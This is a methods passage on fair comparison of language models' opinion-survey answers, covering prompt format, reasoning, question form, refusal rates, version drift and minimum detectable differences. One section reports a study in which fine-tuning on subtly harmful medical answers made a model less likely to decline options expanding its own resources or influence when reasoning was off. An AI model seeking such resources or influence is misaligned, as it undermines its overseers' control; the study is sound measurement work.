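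*RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, measures agreement on the ranking of options separately from agreement on their shares. Models generally found the ranking easier to match, and the hardest test required answers with no statistically significant difference from the human ones. In the example with groups A and B, the 99% model ranks "yes" first, as both groups do, so a ranking measure would show it agreeing equally with both. That measure would hide the groups' different levels of support, but it would also show that the model's apparent preference for group B came only from the shares.

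### Prompt format and reasoning

Comparisons between base and tuned models often change the prompt format along with the model, giving the base model plain text and the tuned model a chat template. Suppose a base model answers "yes" with 60% probability in plain text, and its tuned version does so with 75% probability in plain text and 95% in a chat template. Training accounts for 15 points of the 35-point increase, and the format accounts for the other 20. A researcher who compared only the 60% and the 95% would attribute the whole increase to training.

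Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided this by giving every model the same plain prompt, which ended in "Answer:", although few people use a tuned model that way. A more informative extra test is to give the tuned model both the plain prompt and a chat template. Testing the base model in a chat template too would cover every combination of model and format, but the template's markers may mean little to a model that has rarely or never seen them.

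Filling in "Answer:" for the model creates a different problem, because it prevents the model from opening with a caveat. Once the answer letters' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%, a model that put 30% of its probability on those letters can have the same answer distribution as one that put 95% on them. Researchers should therefore report the total probability on the answer letters next to the score.

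Whether the model reasons before answering can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked each model whether it would take options that expanded its own resources or influence, and counted how often it declined. The figures compare a model trained on 75% harmful answers with one trained only on correct ones.

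| Setting | Change in how often the model declined |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on | −1.2 points, within the noise |
| Reasoning off | −30.4 points |

The weights were the same in both rows. Kaplan's questions are about a model's conduct, not political opinion, so an effect this large may not appear in an opinion survey. But if reasoning is turned on for one model and off for another, we can't know how much of the difference between them comes from that setting.

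### Separate and side-by-side questions

A survey can present two options separately or have the respondent choose between them. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted tests of social bias into both forms and gave them to the same models. In one example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the separate form, the model answers whether the school should hire Mary and, in another request, whether it should hire James. In the side-by-side form, the model chooses which of the two the school should hire. Nothing in the prompt makes either answer correct.

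A model's score is how often it favoured one side minus how often it favoured the other, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the size of this gap on a test that offers men and women various advantages.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 0 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Llama and Qwen look almost equally neutral when asked about each option separately. When the options are presented side by side, Llama picks the woman nearly nine times in ten, while Qwen's choices remain almost even, so a study using only separate questions would have missed the difference. Across the ten models in the main analysis, side-by-side questions usually revealed stronger preferences, but the gap between the two forms of question disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

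A ceiling effect may explain part of this. A model can say "yes" to both candidates without revealing which it prefers, whereas in a forced choice even a slight preference produces consistent answers. Side-by-side comparison is therefore a good way to detect a preference, but not to measure its strength.

These tests measured stereotypes and discrimination, and the gap may not be the same for policy questions. But policy surveys can also use either kind of question. A model might support both higher pensions and lower taxes when asked about each separately, yet consistently choose one when asked to prioritize. Researchers should not place two models on one scale if their scores come from different kinds of question.

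### Differing refusal rates

Refusals leave gaps in the data that are rarely random. In Wightman and colleagues' survey, the models that refused most answered an easier or harder set of questions than the others, so they calculated agreement with European respondents both on the full list and on the questions that every model had answered.

| Model | Refusal rate | Agreement, full list | Agreement, shared questions |
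|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 0.614 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 0.746 | 0.745 |

Removing the disputed questions lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.026 and left the Claude models' scores almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 must have agreed with respondents unusually often on the removed questions. The gap between its score and Claude Sonnet 4.5's grew by about a third, from 0.088 to 0.118. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Medium swapped ranks, but their scores differ very little with or without the disputed questions.

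Comparing models only on questions they all answered is fairer but covers fewer questions. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models the study includes, since adding a cautious model could remove more questions from the comparison. The fairest option is to publish each model's score on the shared questions and on all the questions it answered, along with its refusal rate.

A neutral option causes a similar problem. When Marcuzzi and colleagues offered one, models made fewer definite choices, but those choices were still heavily skewed. A model that often answers neutrally can therefore look unbiased even though its other answers lean as strongly as before. Researchers who score only the non-neutral answers can make the opposite mistake and report a strong lean for a model that hardly ever expresses one.

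### Equal defaults with unequal steerability

Two training methods can produce models with the same default answers but different steerability, so comparing defaults alone isn't enough to choose between them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, recognition training restored the Llama models' steerability while mostly keeping their one-sided defaults. A user who asked for the other side's view would get a much better response after that training, even though the default answers had changed little.

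The paper compares a default to an assistant suggesting recipes with animal products when it doesn't know that the user is vegan. The default matters little if the assistant changes the recipe once it learns this, and a great deal if it doesn't. A survey with neutral prompts can't distinguish these cases. Liu, Xu and colleagues add that models with equal scores can also differ in how easily later prompts or training change their answers.

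### Comparisons across time

Developers update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so results can depend on the date of the test. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through their ordinary user interfaces. Each chatbot rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5, and also rated 15 imaginary reforms. The table shows the average difference between two ratings of the same presidential action.

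| Ratings compared | Average difference | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 for Mistral |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.38 for two settings of Claude Opus 5 |

For most of the chatbots, ratings given 25 days apart differed less from each other than from a competitor's ratings. Most of this 25-day difference was not drift. Two identical requests on the same day already produced different answers, and the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 larger between consecutive days, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions daily. Lengthening the gap from one day to 25 added only another 0.06 to 0.14, with Mistral again the exception.

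Abrupt changes were a bigger risk than gradual ones. Halfway through the month, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The chatbot's ratings became milder, and their average distance from those of the other four chatbots fell from 0.85 to 0.51. A comparison of Mistral with its competitors would have given a different result in early September than in October. Claude Opus 5 was unusually neutral on five days shortly before the release of Opus 5.5, with no visible change in the interface and no known cause. A researcher who tested it on one of those days would have recorded answers that were not typical of the model.

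Vasilyev used a single English prompt, and the ratings measure judgements about consequences, not answers to a standard opinion survey. He also chose the actions with help from Claude Opus 5, one of the models he tested. These limits matter more for conclusions about the presidents than for conclusions about whether the ratings changed over time.

Changes can be much larger between official releases. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of each of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on questions about truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points from one version to the next. When they simulated versions that all had the same underlying score on each test, chance alone produced an average change of 2.22 points. Nearly half of the real changes were declines. Qwen's truthfulness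 score, for instance, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

The audit covers only models with up to 12 billion parameters and mostly uses modified versions of the benchmarks. In half of the transitions, the developer also changed the chat template or the way the model splits text into tokens, so the 8-point change doesn't come only from what the models learned. It is still a good reason not to assume that a survey result from one release holds for the next.

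### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before calling a difference real, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan checked this by testing every model twice. On the questions about resources and influence, the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance.

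He then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear that threshold 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable change in Qwen was about 3 points with reasoning on and 6.5 points with reasoning off, where the answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the model that classified their answers, so adding questions would help more than finding a better classifier.

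The same calculation works for opinion surveys. Suppose the difference between two models' alignment scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The smallest detectable average difference is then 2.8 × 0.15/√n, where n is the number of questions. That gives 0.042 with 100 questions and 0.011 with OpinionQA's 1,498. The real limits are probably higher, because answers to related questions tend to be correlated. For the same reason, six wordings of one question shouldn't count as six questions, and Kaplan's analysis treats them as one.

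A study that finds "no difference" should report how large a difference it can rule out. For example, if the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.04, the study has ruled out a difference larger than 0.04 in either direction, but it has not shown that the models are the same.

### A comparison of two constitutions

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two alignment procedures under unusually well-controlled conditions. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles (the constitution), and a language model uses them to judge which of two replies is better. Those judgements guide reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues trained one model on Anthropic's principles and another on principles from the public.

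To collect the public's principles, they asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Removing duplicates and unusable proposals left 275 statements. An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two groups. A statement with 90% and 85% approval scores 0.77 and passes their threshold of 0.723. One with 95% and 60% scores 0.57 and fails, although most people in both groups support it. About half of the ideas in the final public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more.

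The two models had the same pre-training data, human feedback, training settings, number of steps and random seed, which rules out most of the problems with comparing released models. Huang and colleagues found no measurable difference on OpinionQA in which political groups each model resembled more than others. But the public model's scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe that it refused more questions because its principles included being impartial.

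Refusals are a plausible cause of a drop across all groups, but more concentrated answers can also cause one. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives say "yes", and a model goes from 70% "yes" to 73%. Its score falls by 0.03 with both groups, from 0.90 to 0.87 with liberals and from 0.70 to 0.67 with conservatives. Rescoring both models on the questions that both answered, and comparing the entropy of their answers, would help separate these explanations.

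As this example shows, once a model's answers are more one-sided than either group's, moving further in the same direction doesn't change the gap between the groups' scores. The unchanged political pattern is therefore good evidence against a large shift from one side to the other, but weaker evidence that the model's leaning stayed the same. Every group's score fell, but these drops aren't independent evidence, because all the scores use the same model answers. Each constitution also had only one training run, so the comparison can't show how much runs with the same constitution would differ.

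The survey result is weak evidence of whether the public got the model it asked for. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour, not answers to questions about guns or taxes. If they wanted an impartial assistant, a model that declines to give political opinions may be following their wishes, and its lower OpinionQA score could be a sign of success. The selection rule also favoured principles that both groups supported, which probably removed many that might have shifted the model politically. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

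*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) regards the public model's equal or better performance as a step towards more democratic alignment, while warning that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The better performance was on a test of social bias, where the public model scored lower for bias on all nine dimensions. The OpinionQA scores don't show that it represented Americans' political opinions better, and taken literally they suggest it represented them worse. They also don't show whether either model could argue for a view it didn't favour by default.

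### Controls for a fair comparison

Differences in concentration are the easiest problem to correct when researchers have the full probabilities. They can adjust each model's temperature until its average entropy across the survey matches the human average, then recalculate the scores. In a one-question example, a model at 99% "yes" needs a temperature of about 11 to reach 60%. It then scores 0.95 with group A and 0.80 with group B, the same as a model that started at 60%. Each model should have a single temperature for the whole survey, because adjusting each question separately would erase real differences in how strongly the model favours particular answers.

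| Control | Problem it removes or exposes |
|---|---|
| Match the models' average entropy, and report the ranking of options separately | A model looks closer to a group only because its answers are more or less concentrated |
| Score an even split and a model that always picks the middle option | A group looks well represented because it is divided or moderate |
| Report results on more than one distance measure | The verdict depends on how heavily the measure penalises errors on rare options |
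| Vary the option order and wording | A habit of choosing certain letters or positions looks like an opinion |
| Test tuned models in both plain text and chat format, with the same prefilled text | An effect of the format looks like an effect of training |
| Keep the reasoning setting the same, and test with it on and off | Reasoning hides or creates a difference |
| Ask every model the same type of question, separate or side by side | A forced choice makes one model's preference look stronger |
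| Publish refusal rates, and rescore on shared questions | The models have answered different surveys |
| Ask for each side's view as well as the default | Equal defaults hide unequal steerability |
| Test all models in the same period, record their versions, and repeat on several days | An update or a temporary change looks like a lasting difference |
| Test an unchanged model twice, and state the smallest detectable difference | Random variation looks like a real change, or a small test misses one |
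| Train several copies per method from one base model, with the same data | Luck in one run, or another training choice, looks like an effect of the method |

Researchers who saved their models' full answer probabilities can correct for concentration, add the baselines and compare distance measures without asking any new questions. If they also saved refusals, they can rescore the shared questions. The checks on format, reasoning and steerability require new tests, and repeating the training is usually the most expensive control.
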